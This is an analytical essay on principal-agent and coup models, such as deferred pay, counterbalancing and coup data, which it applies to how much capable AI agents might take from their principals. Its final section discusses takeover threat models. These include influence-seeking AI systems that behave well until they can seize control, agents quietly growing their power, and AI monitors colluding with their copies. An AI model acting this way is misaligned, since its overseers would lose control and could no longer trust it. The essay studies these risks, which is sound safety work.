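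Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the coalition can still credibly threaten the leader, and established once it can't. This distinction helps explain why some dictators fall quickly and others stay for decades.

A coalition that acts on unclear signs will sometimes remove an innocent leader, as DeMarzo and Sannikov's investors dismiss honest managers. A leader who knows this has a reason to strengthen himself even if he would have been content to share power. Parties and councils can help by letting the leader's allies see what he is doing. But Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that such institutions work only while the allies can credibly threaten a rebellion.

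A leader may be in most danger just before he becomes secure. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin in which any group can eliminate the others if its combined power is greater than theirs. Suppose four politicians have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest could eliminate any two of the others, so none of the others wants to be left in a group of three with him. The weaker three have a combined power of 12, so they can remove him. They can also trust each other afterwards, because if two of them eliminated the third, the stronger of the two could then eliminate the weaker. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin compare this to the fall of Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, whom the other Soviet leaders eliminated after Stalin's death. If the strongest politician could quietly raise his power from 10 to 13, he could eliminate all three.

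The coalition also has to get someone to act. Suppose any one member could stop the leader, and that doing so would gain every member 10, but the member who acts would also lose 4. If only one member were able to act, he would. If several could, each is willing to act only if he sees at least a 40 percent chance that nobody else will. When the members all reason this way and can't coordinate, the chance that nobody acts is 16 percent with two members, 32 percent with five and 38 percent with twenty. A large coalition of powerful people can therefore be easier to push aside than a small one. Members may also do nothing because they fear that their rivals would side with the leader, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which explanation is right.

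### Voters who see it coming

Voters can remove an elected leader without a coup, as long as elections still work. In *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2023) study backsliding, in which a government takes every opportunity to make itself harder to remove by democratic means. They ask why the people it will harm don't react in time.

Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, model an incumbent who can leave the rules alone or tilt them in his favour each term. The chance that he stays in office after voters have turned against him, q, starts at zero, and each tilt raises it by an unpredictable amount. The voters want policies they like, and they value democracy only because elections can get them better politicians later.

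Policies lie on a line with the voters' favourite at 0. The incumbent's favourite is somewhere between 0 and 1. In each term the challenger is either a moderate, who agrees with the voters, or an extremist, whose favourite is −1. The harm a policy does to voters is the square of its distance from 0, multiplied here by 100 for convenience.

Suppose the incumbent, at 0.3, has begun to tilt the rules, and the challenger is an extremist. Voters lose 9 a term if they keep the incumbent and 100 if they elect the extremist. If they elect the extremist, they would need eleven more terms to make up the extra loss, even if they were sure of getting a moderate at every later election. They may well keep the incumbent, although they know they are giving up the power to remove him. If he were at 0.7, they would lose 49 a term by keeping him, and they would make up the extra loss from electing the extremist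 in two more terms.

A popular incumbent can therefore dismantle the checks on his office with the voters' consent, and an unpopular one may do it without their consent. Suppose tilting the rules would turn every voter against the incumbent but still give him a 40 percent chance of staying in office. He would leave the rules alone if he had a 60 percent chance of winning fairly, but tilt them if he had only a 10 percent chance. Voters who expect him to tilt the rules abandon him even when the challenger is worse, which gives him more reason to do so. In Luo and Przeworski's model, democracy is safe only when the incumbent is neither very popular nor very unpopular, so that voters are willing to punish him and he has enough to lose.

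Voters who care about democracy may still put up with some manipulation. In a 2020 model by Svolik, which Grillo and colleagues summarise, informed voters dislike manipulation, but those with extreme views accept it to get policies closer to those views. The more such voters there are, the more the incumbent manipulates.

Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, put more weight on confusion. Drawing on sixteen cases from Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States, they argue that gradual abuses divide and disorient the opposition. All sixteen are cases of backsliding, so we can't use them to estimate how often an opposition stops a leader after his first few steps. The two explanations imply different remedies. Earlier warnings would help a confused opposition but would do little for voters who have already weighed the danger and prefer the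 incumbent, because those voters need a better challenger.

Small steps can also get past a court or rival party that understands them. In Grillo and colleagues' general framework, opposing a measure is a burden on such a body and succeeds only some of the time. Suppose the burden is equivalent to 5 units of harm and opposition works half the time. A measure that would do 80 units of harm is worth opposing, since opposition prevents 40 on average. If the leader divides it into ten measures that each do 8 units of harm, opposing any one of them prevents only 4 on average, which is less than the burden. A court that considers each measure separately lets all ten through. To find the first measure worth opposing, it would have to count the harm from the later ones too.

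### Buying peace with a share of power

Principals sometimes hand over power themselves. In *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024), a ruler faces an opposition that can threaten a revolt only in some years. He can pay it not to revolt in those years, but he can't credibly promise to keep paying once the danger has passed. He may therefore have to offer something lasting, such as a ministry or control of a region. This makes his promise more credible, but it also gives the opposition a better chance of winning if it later revolts, which Paine calls the threat-enhancing effect.

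In one of Paine's examples, a revolt succeeds with probability 0.6 and permanently destroys a quarter of the country's output. Income next year is worth 85 percent as much as income now. Suppose output is 100 a year and the opposition is dangerous three years in ten. A revolt is then worth 0.6 × 75 = 45 a year to the opposition. If the ruler paid it the entire 100 in every dangerous year and nothing in the others, that would be worth only about 40 a year, so money alone cannot prevent a revolt.

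Suppose that sharing power would raise q from 0.6 to 0.8. The opposition could then expect 60 a year from a revolt, so the ruler has to let it have 60 and keeps 40. Fighting at once would leave him with 0.4 × 75 = 30 on average, so he prefers to share. But if sharing power would raise q to 0.95, he would have to give up about 71 and would keep only 29. He would rather provoke a revolt while he is still stronger. In general, if a revolt destroys a fraction μ of output, he is willing to share power only if

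increase in q ≤ μ/(1 − μ),

which is one-third here.

Both sides lose when the ruler refuses. If the opposition could commit to bargaining as though q had risen only to 0.8, it would get 60 instead of 45, and the ruler would get 40 instead of 30. But the ruler has no reason to believe such a promise, because the opposition would gain by using all of its new strength. The deal fails because the agent cannot make a credible promise to the principal, whereas in most of the earlier models the principal could not make one to the agent.

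Even a ruler who would rather share power than fight may face a revolt. With q rising to 0.8, an opposition sure of a deal in the next dangerous year would do better to take this year's money and wait, which is worth about 53 a year to it. The ruler may therefore offer only money and hope that the opposition waits, but in Paine's model it sometimes revolts instead.

The same strength can help protect a deal, because a ruler finds it harder to take back a ministry from someone who can defend it. Similarly, an army too large for the government to cut can trust the government's promises. But a ruler is also more prone to reverse a deal when the opposition would be more likely to win a revolt, according to Paine's abstract for the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics session in January 2026.

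Paine gives the example of Chad, where a peace agreement in 1979 divided the presidency, vice presidency and defence ministry among the three main warring parties. The defence minister used his troops to attack the government and defeated it by 1982. The problem developed more slowly for medieval European kings, who were short of coin and rewarded their supporters with land. The families who inherited the land built up wealth and armies of their own, and the French kings were weaker than the most powerful duchies for centuries. These cases show that the effect can be large, but not how often power sharing fails because of it.

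### When rents compound

In Paine's model, the opposition's strength jumps once, when the ruler shares power. If an agent can use ordinary pay to improve its position, its strength can grow every time the principal pays it.

In a simple example, an agent guards a prize worth 100 and gets nothing if it tries to seize the prize and fails. The principal keeps it loyal by paying it 100q each period, where q is the probability that a seizure would succeed. The agent saves all its pay, and every 10 it saves raises q by 0.05. Initially, q is 0.2, and the agent's work brings in 40 each period.

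| Period | q | Payment | What the principal keeps of the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 45 | −5 |
| 4 | 0.675 | 67.5 | −27.5 |

After the fourth payment, q would exceed 1, so the agent could take the prize at any time. By then the principal would have paid 162.5, more than the prize is worth. If the agent could not turn pay into power, the payment would stay at 20 and the principal would keep 20 every period.

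A principal who looks only at the current period sees nothing wrong at first, since the agent is loyal and brings in more than it costs. By the third period the agent costs more than it brings in, but refusing to pay then carries a 45 percent chance of losing the prize, compared with 20 percent in the first period.

More generally, suppose the agent saves a share s of its pay, each unit saved raises q by k, the prize is worth V, and a fraction d of the agent's advantage wears off each period. Then q is multiplied each period by

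(1 + skV)(1 − d).

In the table, k is 0.005, s is 1 and d is 0, so q grows by half each period. If a third of the advantage wore off each period, the agent's savings would be just enough to keep q at 0.2. q grows faster when the prize is more valuable, because the agent's pay rises with the prize's value. If the prize were worth 1,000 and nothing wore off, a single payment would take q past 1.

The illustration assumes that the principal does nothing to strengthen its own position. In *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan 2025), everyone can invest in power, which wears off without upkeep and raises the chance of winning conflicts over resources. Extra power is most useful in a close contest. A little more of it raises the chance of winning about five times as much between evenly matched rivals as when one already wins 95 percent of the time. Closely matched rivals therefore keep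 pace with each other, while one who has fallen far behind may give up. Papazyan finds that equality always becomes unstable once a society has enough competitors, and that power then ends up with a few of them. The result is theoretical and applies to unchecked competition among players who do not plan ahead.

Whether the agent's rent stays at 20 or keeps growing depends on whether the agent can use its pay to strengthen its position for the next round, and on whether the principal notices while it would still lose little by refusing. An agent that expects to be noticed may choose to grow more slowly. Paine points to models of international conflict in which a rising power holds back its growth so that a declining one won't start a war. In the illustration, an agent that saved only a tenth of its pay would raise q by 5 percent a period instead of 50. It would ask for 21 in the second period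 instead of 30, and q would still pass 1 after 33 payments.

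## How rulers restrain powerful agents, and how well it works

A ruler who notices in time that an agent is growing stronger can cut its pay, delay its rewards so that it has something to lose, set up a second armed force to resist it, or pay it so well that it has no wish to rebel.

### Rewards that come later

Myerson's *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy* (2015) models governors who can embezzle or openly rebel. The ruler can't see embezzlement, but he can see the crises it makes more likely. In a numerical example from Myerson's lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, a province has a crisis once every ten years on average under an honest governor, and three times as often under a corrupt one. Corruption is worth 1 a year to the governor, and a rebellion is worth 5 on average.

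Corruption adds 0.2 crises a year, so it stops being worthwhile if each crisis reduces the governor's promised future pay by 1/0.2 = 5. An honest governor also loses this amount when a crisis happens by bad luck. She would rebel if she then expected less than 5 from staying in office, so the ruler must always owe her at least 10.

Suppose a ruler owes a governor exactly 10 when a crisis occurs. The crisis cuts her promised pay to 5, and he can't leave it there, because the next crisis would cut it to nothing and she would rebel. If she knew he would dismiss her, she would rebel now, since she hears of the crisis before he does. So he calls her to court, where she can't rebel, and holds a trial. He is equally likely to send her back to her province, owing her 10 again, or to dismiss her with nothing. The trial is worth 5 to her on average, just enough to make her attend.

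Trials are expensive for the ruler. In this example, he has to promise every new governor 10, and a candidate has only 1 to pay for the office, so each replacement costs him 9. He can avoid most replacements by postponing pay, because if he owes a governor a lot, he can penalise her several times before her job is at risk. If governors trust him to honour a debt of up to 25, he pays a new governor nothing until the debt reaches 25, which takes about eleven years without a crisis. He then pays her 1.75 a year. After a crisis, he suspends her pay for about three years, which punishes her without removing her.

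If governors trusted the ruler only up to a limit of 10, he would dismiss 5 percent of them a year. With a limit of 25, he would eventually dismiss about 0.03 percent a year, but by then he would have an entrenched aristocracy with large claims on him.

He also has a growing reason to cheat. By dismissing a governor to whom he owes 25, he replaces that debt with one of 10 and collects 1 from her successor. Even at a trial, he gains 1 by convicting. Myerson mentions Louis XIV, who constantly schemed to push out senior aristocrats whose families had served his father or grandfather. Governors who expect this will discount the ruler's promises, so the scheme works only if

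value of rebellion + penalty for a crisis ≤ the most that governors trust the ruler to owe.

If a governor acquired a better army and rebellion became worth 20 to her, the ruler would have to owe her 25 in future pay to keep her both honest and loyal. She would not believe a promise of more than 25, so if rebellion were worth more than 20, no promise of future pay would be enough.

A ruler whom governors barely trust may do better to tolerate embezzlement. In another version of the example, each crisis costs the ruler 9. If the most that governors trust him to owe is less than 12.4, he promises a new governor only the 5 needed to prevent rebellion, and lets her embezzle until her promised pay has grown enough for penalties to work. Myerson compares this to factory managers in communist Hungary, where the state may have been unable to promise anyone high rewards.

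### A council that can depose the ruler

Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, argues that a ruler must judge governors in front of other high officials. If he cheated a governor, the officials would stop trusting him and might rebel. Myerson gives the example of England around 1180, when the king's treasurer went through each sheriff's accounts on a chequered tablecloth while a bishop, the chancellor and other important men watched.

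Witnesses are not always enough. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models a leader who needs captains to fight for him and can pay them only after he wins. In the paper's example, the country yields 90 a year, and a rival challenges the ruler every five years on average. The leader and his rivals each have 30 captains, so each battle is even. A captain will fight for a promise of 2.5 a year, which leaves the leader 15.

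Once in power, the leader can keep paying the captains, which is worth 100 to him in total, or he can cheat them and keep the whole 90 a year until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360. He will cheat if the captains can punish him only by staying at home for the next battle. If they can depose him at once, cheating gets him nothing, so he pays.

Captains who can foresee this won't fight for a leader they can't depose, and a leader without captains loses his first battle. Just before that battle, a council with the power to remove him is worth 50 to him. He therefore has a reason to accept limits on his power voluntarily, whereas in the usual picture a ruler accepts them only when someone forces him to.

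The captains must also learn when the leader has cheated one of them. A leader who deals with each captain separately can quietly stop paying a few of them. In the example, such a leader could not credibly recruit anyone against rivals with more than about 12 captains. A court where the captains meet regularly solves this problem, because they can notice even an unexplained absence and suspect that something is wrong.

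But a council strong enough to enforce the captains' pay could also demand more than 2.5. Myerson answers that each captain supports the leader as long as he expects the others to, so how much they demand depends on what they all think they are owed. If they insisted on equal shares with the leader, each recruit would reduce everyone else's share, so they would keep the group small. If rival groups did the same, each group would have 18 members instead of 30.

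A ruler can also set up a council that has no power. In Meng's *Accessing the State*, institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state, and so the means to challenge him. The coalition in Svolik's model likewise can no longer restrain the leader once he has grown too strong for it to remove.

### Dividing the armed forces

Many rulers set up presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's chain of command, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) found that it makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, but did not find that it makes them rarer. Her data cover security forces in 110 countries over fifty years (*6+1 Questions*, 2021).

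Counterbalancing might prevent coups by making them hard to plan, since commanders of separate forces rarely meet and would attract suspicion if they did. De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that the difficulty of planning mattered less than the willingness of some forces to fight back. A presidential guard has good reason to resist because the new rulers may disband it, and the plotters' promises to keep it are no more credible than a new democracy's promises to its army.

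A new counterweight can still provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin's 2020 book finds that creating one raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. The no-seizure constraint suggests why. Suppose an army values power at 100, would have nothing after a failed coup, and has a seizure probability q of 0.5. A coup is then worth 50 to the army, so it stays loyal if its current position is worth 55. The ruler creates a guard that lowers q to 0.3, but funds and elevates the guard by taking money and status from the army. A coup is now worth only 30, but the army's position is worth 25, so it rebels even though it is less likely to win than before. It has even more reason to rebel while the guard is still recruiting and q is close to 0.5.

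The overall benefit may therefore be small. If a counterweight reduced the success rate of coup attempts from 50 to 30 percent but raised the yearly chance of an attempt from 4 to 6 percent, the ruler's yearly risk of losing power would fall only from 2 to 1.8 percent. If the chance of an attempt rose to 7 percent, his risk would instead rise to 2.1 percent. A reviewer of the book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was also unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, based on their own research.

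De Bruin cannot rule out that causation runs the other way, because a ruler who expects a coup has more reason to create a guard. She found that military strength was only weakly related to counterbalancing and to whether coups succeeded, so differences in strength probably do not explain her results on coup success.

The type of force may matter too. New militias and intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. The case studies only partly fit this pattern. The police forces created in Sierra Leone and Cuba provoked less trouble than Mali's militia, but Ghana's presidential guard failed to protect Kwame Nkrumah when the army overthrew him in 1966.

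Counterbalancing has other drawbacks. If armed forces take opposite sides in a coup, the fighting may continue. De Bruin found that coups rarely lead to civil war, but are more likely to when an armed counterweight exists. In the Dominican Republic, a 1963 coup was bloodless, but a 1965 coup became a civil war. De Bruin also cites work by Caitlin Talmadge and others showing that measures against coups can make an army worse at fighting foreign enemies. The ruler in McMahon and Slantchev's model faces a similar tradeoff when she keeps her general short of resources.

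A guard that protects a ruler can also overthrow one, as Niger's has done. Ehigiator (2026) reports in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* that mutinous soldiers attacked sites around the capital in late August. The presidential guard drove them back from the palace and, according to a diplomatic source, retook the air base with Russian help. The ruler it saved, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, commanded the same guard in 2023 and used it to overthrow the elected president.

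### Paying the army more

Better pay should reduce coups if it brings soldiers closer to the no-coup wage. Jonathan Powell's 2012 study found fewer coups where armies were better funded, which fits this prediction. But comparing countries can easily mislead, because governments that fear a coup have the most reason to raise pay.

Suppose the yearly risk of a coup attempt without extra pay would be 10 percent in unstable countries and 2 percent in stable ones, and extra pay halves the risk. If only the unstable countries provide it, their risk falls to 5 percent, which is still above the stable countries' 2 percent. An observer would see more frequent coup attempts where pay is high and might conclude that higher pay causes them, even though it halved the risk.

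The opposite mistake is also possible, because a government that is safe for other reasons, such as a growing economy, may be able to afford generous pay it does not need. Soldiers who seize power can also raise their own budget, so high spending may result from an earlier coup. To measure the effect of pay, a researcher would need a case in which soldiers' pay changed for reasons unrelated to the danger of a coup, much as Niehaus and Sukhtankar used a change in Orissa's public wage to study theft.

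### How often coups happen and succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides the most widely used list of coups. It counts illegal and overt attempts by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government, and treats an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses a broader definition and also lists 281 conspiracies, which the table leaves out.

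| Data | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, earlier version | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Powell and Thyne, later version | 1950–2024 | 491 | 245 | 49.9% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |

About half of all coup attempts succeed, but attempts are rare. Powell and Thyne's later figures amount to roughly one attempt per country every 25 years.

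Coup attempts have also become less common. Powell and Thyne's two totals work out to about 7.5 attempts a year up to 2010 and 2.4 a year from 2011 to 2024, though the second figure is approximate because it comes from comparing two versions of the data. The decline has not been steady. De Bruin lists attempts in Mali, Niger, Guinea, Chad, Sudan and Myanmar in 2021 alone. Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa* notes that an elite army unit took power in Madagascar in October 2025. Powell and Thyne have since added the attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and say that substantial revisions to the data will follow.

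### What the coup data can test

These figures cover only armies that attempted a coup, so the q of a typical army may be well below 0.5. Suppose nine armies in ten have a q of 0.1 and stay loyal, while the tenth has a q of 0.5 and rebels. Half of all attempts would succeed, but the average q across armies would be only 0.14. Plotters can also wait for a good moment, such as when the president is abroad, so even their own q is usually lower than their success rate suggests.

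The value of power, V, is as hard to observe. Suppose soldiers stay loyal in jobs worth 30 to them, and would have nothing after a failed coup. If they value power at 100 and their chance of success, q, is 0.3, the government is paying them exactly enough. But q may be 0.05, in which case the government could pay them much less. If they rebel, a q of 0.4 would explain it. Anyone who can choose q and V afterwards can make the no-seizure constraint fit almost any outcome, so data on coups can't show whether a government pays the right amount.

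Researchers can more easily test the direction of an effect. De Bruin found that counterweights make coups less likely to succeed, which supports the idea that rulers can lower q. A lower q alone should also make attempts rarer, but she did not find this. The models can explain this result if counterweights also make loyal service less valuable to the army, though her data do not measure how much soldiers value their positions.

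Myerson's account of deferred reward is even harder to test, because a researcher would have to know how much officials expected their ruler to pay them in future and how far they trusted him. The English Exchequer and the French court show that rulers faced the problem he describes, but they don't show that his solution explains why some rulers lasted longer.

### Collusion and the power to punish

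All these restraints weaken if the agents can collude. In Myerson's example, a governor who rebels alone can expect 5. If several governors who rebelled together could expect 25 each, the ruler would have to owe each of them 30, which is more than they trust him to pay. A presidential guard can't protect a ruler from an army it has made a deal with, and AI systems that monitor other copies of themselves could fail for the same reason. Higher pay also buys less loyalty if soldiers can easily find allies, because this raises their q.

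A council can restrain the ruler only if its members can act together. They have to unite when he cheats one of them, but not when he treats them fairly and they want more. A ruler who keeps his agents apart to prevent a coup also makes it harder for them to hold him to his promises, so he may have to pay them more now because they don't trust him to pay later.

Someone must also remain able to punish the agent. A ruler can withhold a governor's pay only while he controls the treasury, and high wages deter soldiers only if those who attempt a coup risk losing them. When the ruler's own forces are too weak, a third party may be able to step in, as Russian troops reportedly did in Niger. But troops strong enough to defeat a ruler's army on his behalf could probably also do it for someone else, and he has no way to punish them if they do.

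## Whether AI agents' rents would stay modest

Researchers have argued since 2019 about how much capable AI agents would take from the people they work for, and much of the dispute is about whether anyone could still punish the agents. An AI agent's rent could be extra computing capacity, money or influence that it can use for its own purposes.

### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's reply

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people might gradually lose control of AI. One danger is that AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure. For example, an automated police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Another danger is that some systems seek influence. Developers select systems that score well in training, and an influence-seeking system has good reason to score well because people give more responsibility to systems that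 seem helpful.

Such systems would behave well at first. But people would eventually rely on automation so much that they could not recover if many systems failed together. The systems would then have more to gain from taking control than from cooperating. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. Under the no-seizure constraint, these systems cooperate only while q is low, so they could try to take control without any change in their goals.

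The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this does not fit what economists know about agents. He thinks rents plausibly grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI agents did twice as much for us, they would keep about twice as much and we would still be better off. Economists have found that many things make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination among agents, but they have not found that greater intelligence does. Most models already assume that agents reason perfectly, and rents in those models are still modest.

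Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs advisers to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects the child would be better off with more capable advisers. He allows that AI may be a special case, but thinks people who believe this have to argue for it.

### Reasoning well and seizing power

Hanson is right that rational agents don't automatically earn huge rents. The shop manager reasoned perfectly, but her rent was 5 because she could only work or slack, and a cleverer manager with the same two options would have earned the same. Soldiers in the coup models reason just as well, and an oligarchy could afford to keep them loyal even when a coup was certain to succeed. But a more capable agent may also have more options, and a better chance of succeeding at whichever it chooses.

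Suppose an agent earns 100 for its principal and could seize assets worth 200 with probability q = 0.1. If it gets nothing when it fails, the principal has to pay it 20. The table shows what happens if a more capable agent doubles both the earnings and the assets.

| Agent | Earnings | Value of seizure V | q | Pay needed | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 80 |
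| More productive, no better at seizure | 200 | 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 160 |
| More productive and better at seizure | 200 | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 80 |
| More productive and much better at seizure | 200 | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 0 |

Hanson's proportional growth appears in the second row, where q stays the same. When q reaches 0.3, the whole gain from the improvement goes to the agent as pay, and at higher values of q the principal would do better to keep the original agent. A principal who can limit the agent's resources, as McMahon and Slantchev's ruler does with her general, may be able to stop q from rising.

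Christiano made a different objection to the example of the rich child, arguing that the child may suffer when a neighbouring king gets much smarter advisers, because the child has to rely more on advisers to keep up. Hanson asked for a concrete model in which two competitors both end up worse off because the available agents have become smarter.

Such a model is easy to construct. Suppose two young monarchs each have 50 a year when they govern alone. If only one hires brilliant advisers, that monarch has 70 after paying them and the other has 10. If both hire them, the advantages cancel out and each has 20 after paying them. Whatever the other does, each monarch does better by hiring, so both hire and both lose 30. These numbers are invented, and with smaller rents both monarchs could come out ahead. But the example shows how competition can weaken a limit on rents. The shop owner and the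 ruler choosing a vizier were protected by that limit because they could turn down an expensive agent without falling behind a rival. More detailed models of AI agents that take resources, such as Mohseni's and Pinter's, address Hanson's request more directly.

### Child rulers and their regents

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III was the protector of the young Edward V of England, but deposed him and probably had him killed. In the kingdom of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong also mentioned the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest, although he was an adult by then. Armstrong concluded that Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals strong enough to stop AI agents from abusing their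 power.

Advisers have deposed many adult rulers as well as children, so examples of deposed children don't show that a gap in ability makes agents more dangerous. That would require evidence that child rulers fell more often than adults. Hanson likewise replied that a few examples can't show that smarter agents cause more trouble on average. Armstrong's cases support the narrower point that agents sometimes remove their principals, which economists seldom include among agency problems.

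The best European data do not show that young monarchs were easier to depose. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) covers 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Domestic rivals deposed about a third of them, counting murders and deaths in civil wars. The risk of being deposed rose 2 percent with each additional year of age at accession, so someone crowned at ten faced about a third less risk than someone crowned at thirty. With a narrower definition of deposition, the effect of age was smaller and not statistically significant.

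Kokkonen and Sundell did not test children separately, and a steady trend across all ages could hide a few dangerous years in childhood. They also treat regents as servants of the monarch, so a regent who takes all real power but leaves the child on the throne isn't counted as deposing the monarch. Christiano's scenario includes leaders who keep their titles but whose orders nobody follows, and these data would miss a similar loss of control.

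Young European monarchs were especially likely to die violently, according to a University of Cambridge article on the criminologist Manuel Eisner's study of 1,513 monarchs. Murder accounted for 15 percent of all the monarchs' deaths, but the article doesn't give separate rates for young and old. History Today's *Minor Monarchs* argues that a child's rule did not inevitably lead to instability.

Chinese history offers more direct evidence about regents. Chen and Lin (2026), in *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China*, found that 35.7 percent of 1,948 rulers died unnaturally. Peasant uprisings caused only 1.4 percent of these deaths, while relatives, trusted ministers and invading armies caused the rest. Rulers who came to the throne under a regency of ministers were more likely to be killed. Ministers may have become regents most often when the succession was already in trouble, so the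 regency may not have caused all the extra danger.

*Matriarch for the Patriarch* (2025) finds that child emperors were more secure under female regents, whom custom protected from purges but discouraged from seizing power. This fits the no-seizure constraint, because these regents had less to fear from staying loyal and less to gain from a takeover. The custom sometimes failed, as when Cixi seized power.

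Institutions also mattered in Europe. Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within the same countries and found that monarchs' risk of being deposed was about 66 percent lower when the eldest son inherited than when elites elected the monarch. They argue that a young heir has time to wait for the throne, and that elites who know who will rule next have less reason to fight over it. A regent, by contrast, loses the job when the child grows up, and so has less to gain from staying loyal as that date approaches.

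The evidence gives clearer support to Armstrong's view that institutions matter than to the idea that weaker principals are in greater danger. It is also an imperfect guide to AI, because a child monarch grows up and can then judge the regent's advice, whereas people may become less able to judge AI systems' work as the systems improve.

### Ordinary rents and later harm

In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined whether economic models of agents count against Christiano's scenario. They asked Christiano whether he expected unusually high rents. He said no, and that he expected AI systems to gain influence through fairly ordinary rents and later use it against people's interests. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer. Her rent may have been small, and a model that measures it would not include the shooting.

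They therefore concluded that the models are consistent with Christiano's scenario but can't show how likely it is. Hanson responded that he had said those who expect AI to be radically different carry the burden of argument, and that he had never called the literature strong evidence against high rents. He also complained that anyone can dismiss any theory by pointing out that its assumptions may be false.

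The seizure models partly close the gap that Carlier and Davidson identified, because in these models the pay an agent must receive now depends on what it could do later. The agent in the earlier example, which saved its pay and used it to improve its position, received 20 in the first period and needed 30 in the second. If the principal did not notice the change, it would keep paying 20, and the rent would look modest until the agent tried to seize the prize. A low rent can therefore mean either that an agent has little power or that the principal has underestimated that power.

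A crisis could hasten or delay the break, depending on how it affects the agent. Christiano expects the break to come during a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, when people would find it hardest to recover. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a grave outside threat discourages a coup, because a general who seized power would have to face the threat himself. An AI system would have this reason to wait only if the crisis threatened it too, which a cyberattack on data centres might do but a famine probably would not.

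Carlier and Davidson also suggest that competition could reduce AI agents' rents, since copying an AI system is much easier than training another skilled worker. Copies should help against entrenchment, because an agent can't demand much for being hard to replace if a replacement is ready. But if an AI agent has nothing to lose, its copies don't either, so they would not remove the rent in the shop example, where a rival who accepted a smaller bonus would have slacked.

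### Weak principals and unforeseen actions

Carlier and Davidson searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and, after consulting several contract theorists, found only two. Hanson said that some such models exist and don't show huge additional rents. A handful of models can't settle the question, especially since, as Carlier and Davidson point out, results in this field are very sensitive to small changes in assumptions. Among the seizure models, Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja's *A Relational Theory of Autocracy* makes the outcome depend on the ruler's ability, and in it incompetent rulers are more likely to govern alone.

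Christiano argued that economists usually represent a difference in intelligence as a difference in information, which creates rents. Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information create rents, such as an agent's knowledge of its own ability and effort, and he saw no obvious reason for smarter agents to have much more of that information. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) identifies several sources of hidden information in AI agents. An agent may have read material that its supervisor has not, its internal calculations are hard to interpret, and its explanation may leave out the reasoning behind its decision.

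Rauba and colleagues think economists' tools can help, but in their worked example a mine owner pays an employee a bonus for finding gold. Like the shop manager with her original two options, the employee can only work or slack, and can't take the mine.

Sometimes the principal does not know what the agent can do. Carlier and Davidson discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Most economic models rule out such surprises by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Economists told Carlier and Davidson that models without this assumption are uninformative, because their conclusions follow almost directly from what the modeller puts in. Hanson disagreed, pointing out that the same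 is true of supply and demand.

A principal who doesn't know everything an agent could seize may have to pay it much more to be sure of its loyalty. Suppose the best seizure the principal knows about is worth 20 to the agent, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent has found another worth 60. To be sure of the agent's loyalty, the principal has to pay 60 every time, although 20 would be enough nine times out of ten. If the principal can't put an upper limit on the value of what the agent might discover, no payment is certain to be enough.

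### Training as the contract

Almost all of these models assume outside enforcement. Carlier and Davidson think this assumption could hold if AI systems were about as capable as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforced the rules. It would fail if AI became too powerful for police and courts to restrain.

Some people argue that courts are irrelevant because developers direct AI systems by training them, so the training is the contract. On this view, the contract is self-enforcing, since a system with a goal has a reason to protect that goal from change. Carlier and Davidson answered that training and enforcement have different effects. In a model, training would determine what the agent wants, and enforcement would determine what happens if it breaks the rules.

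If training worked perfectly, it could remove the rent. An agent that places no value on taking control has a V of zero, so the principal does not need to offer it a rent even when q is 1. But suppose training fails for 5 percent of agents, each of which values control at 200, and nobody can tell which ones they are. If q is 0.5 and a failed takeover leaves an agent with nothing, the principal has to offer every agent a job worth 100 or accept a 2.5 percent chance that a given agent will seize control.

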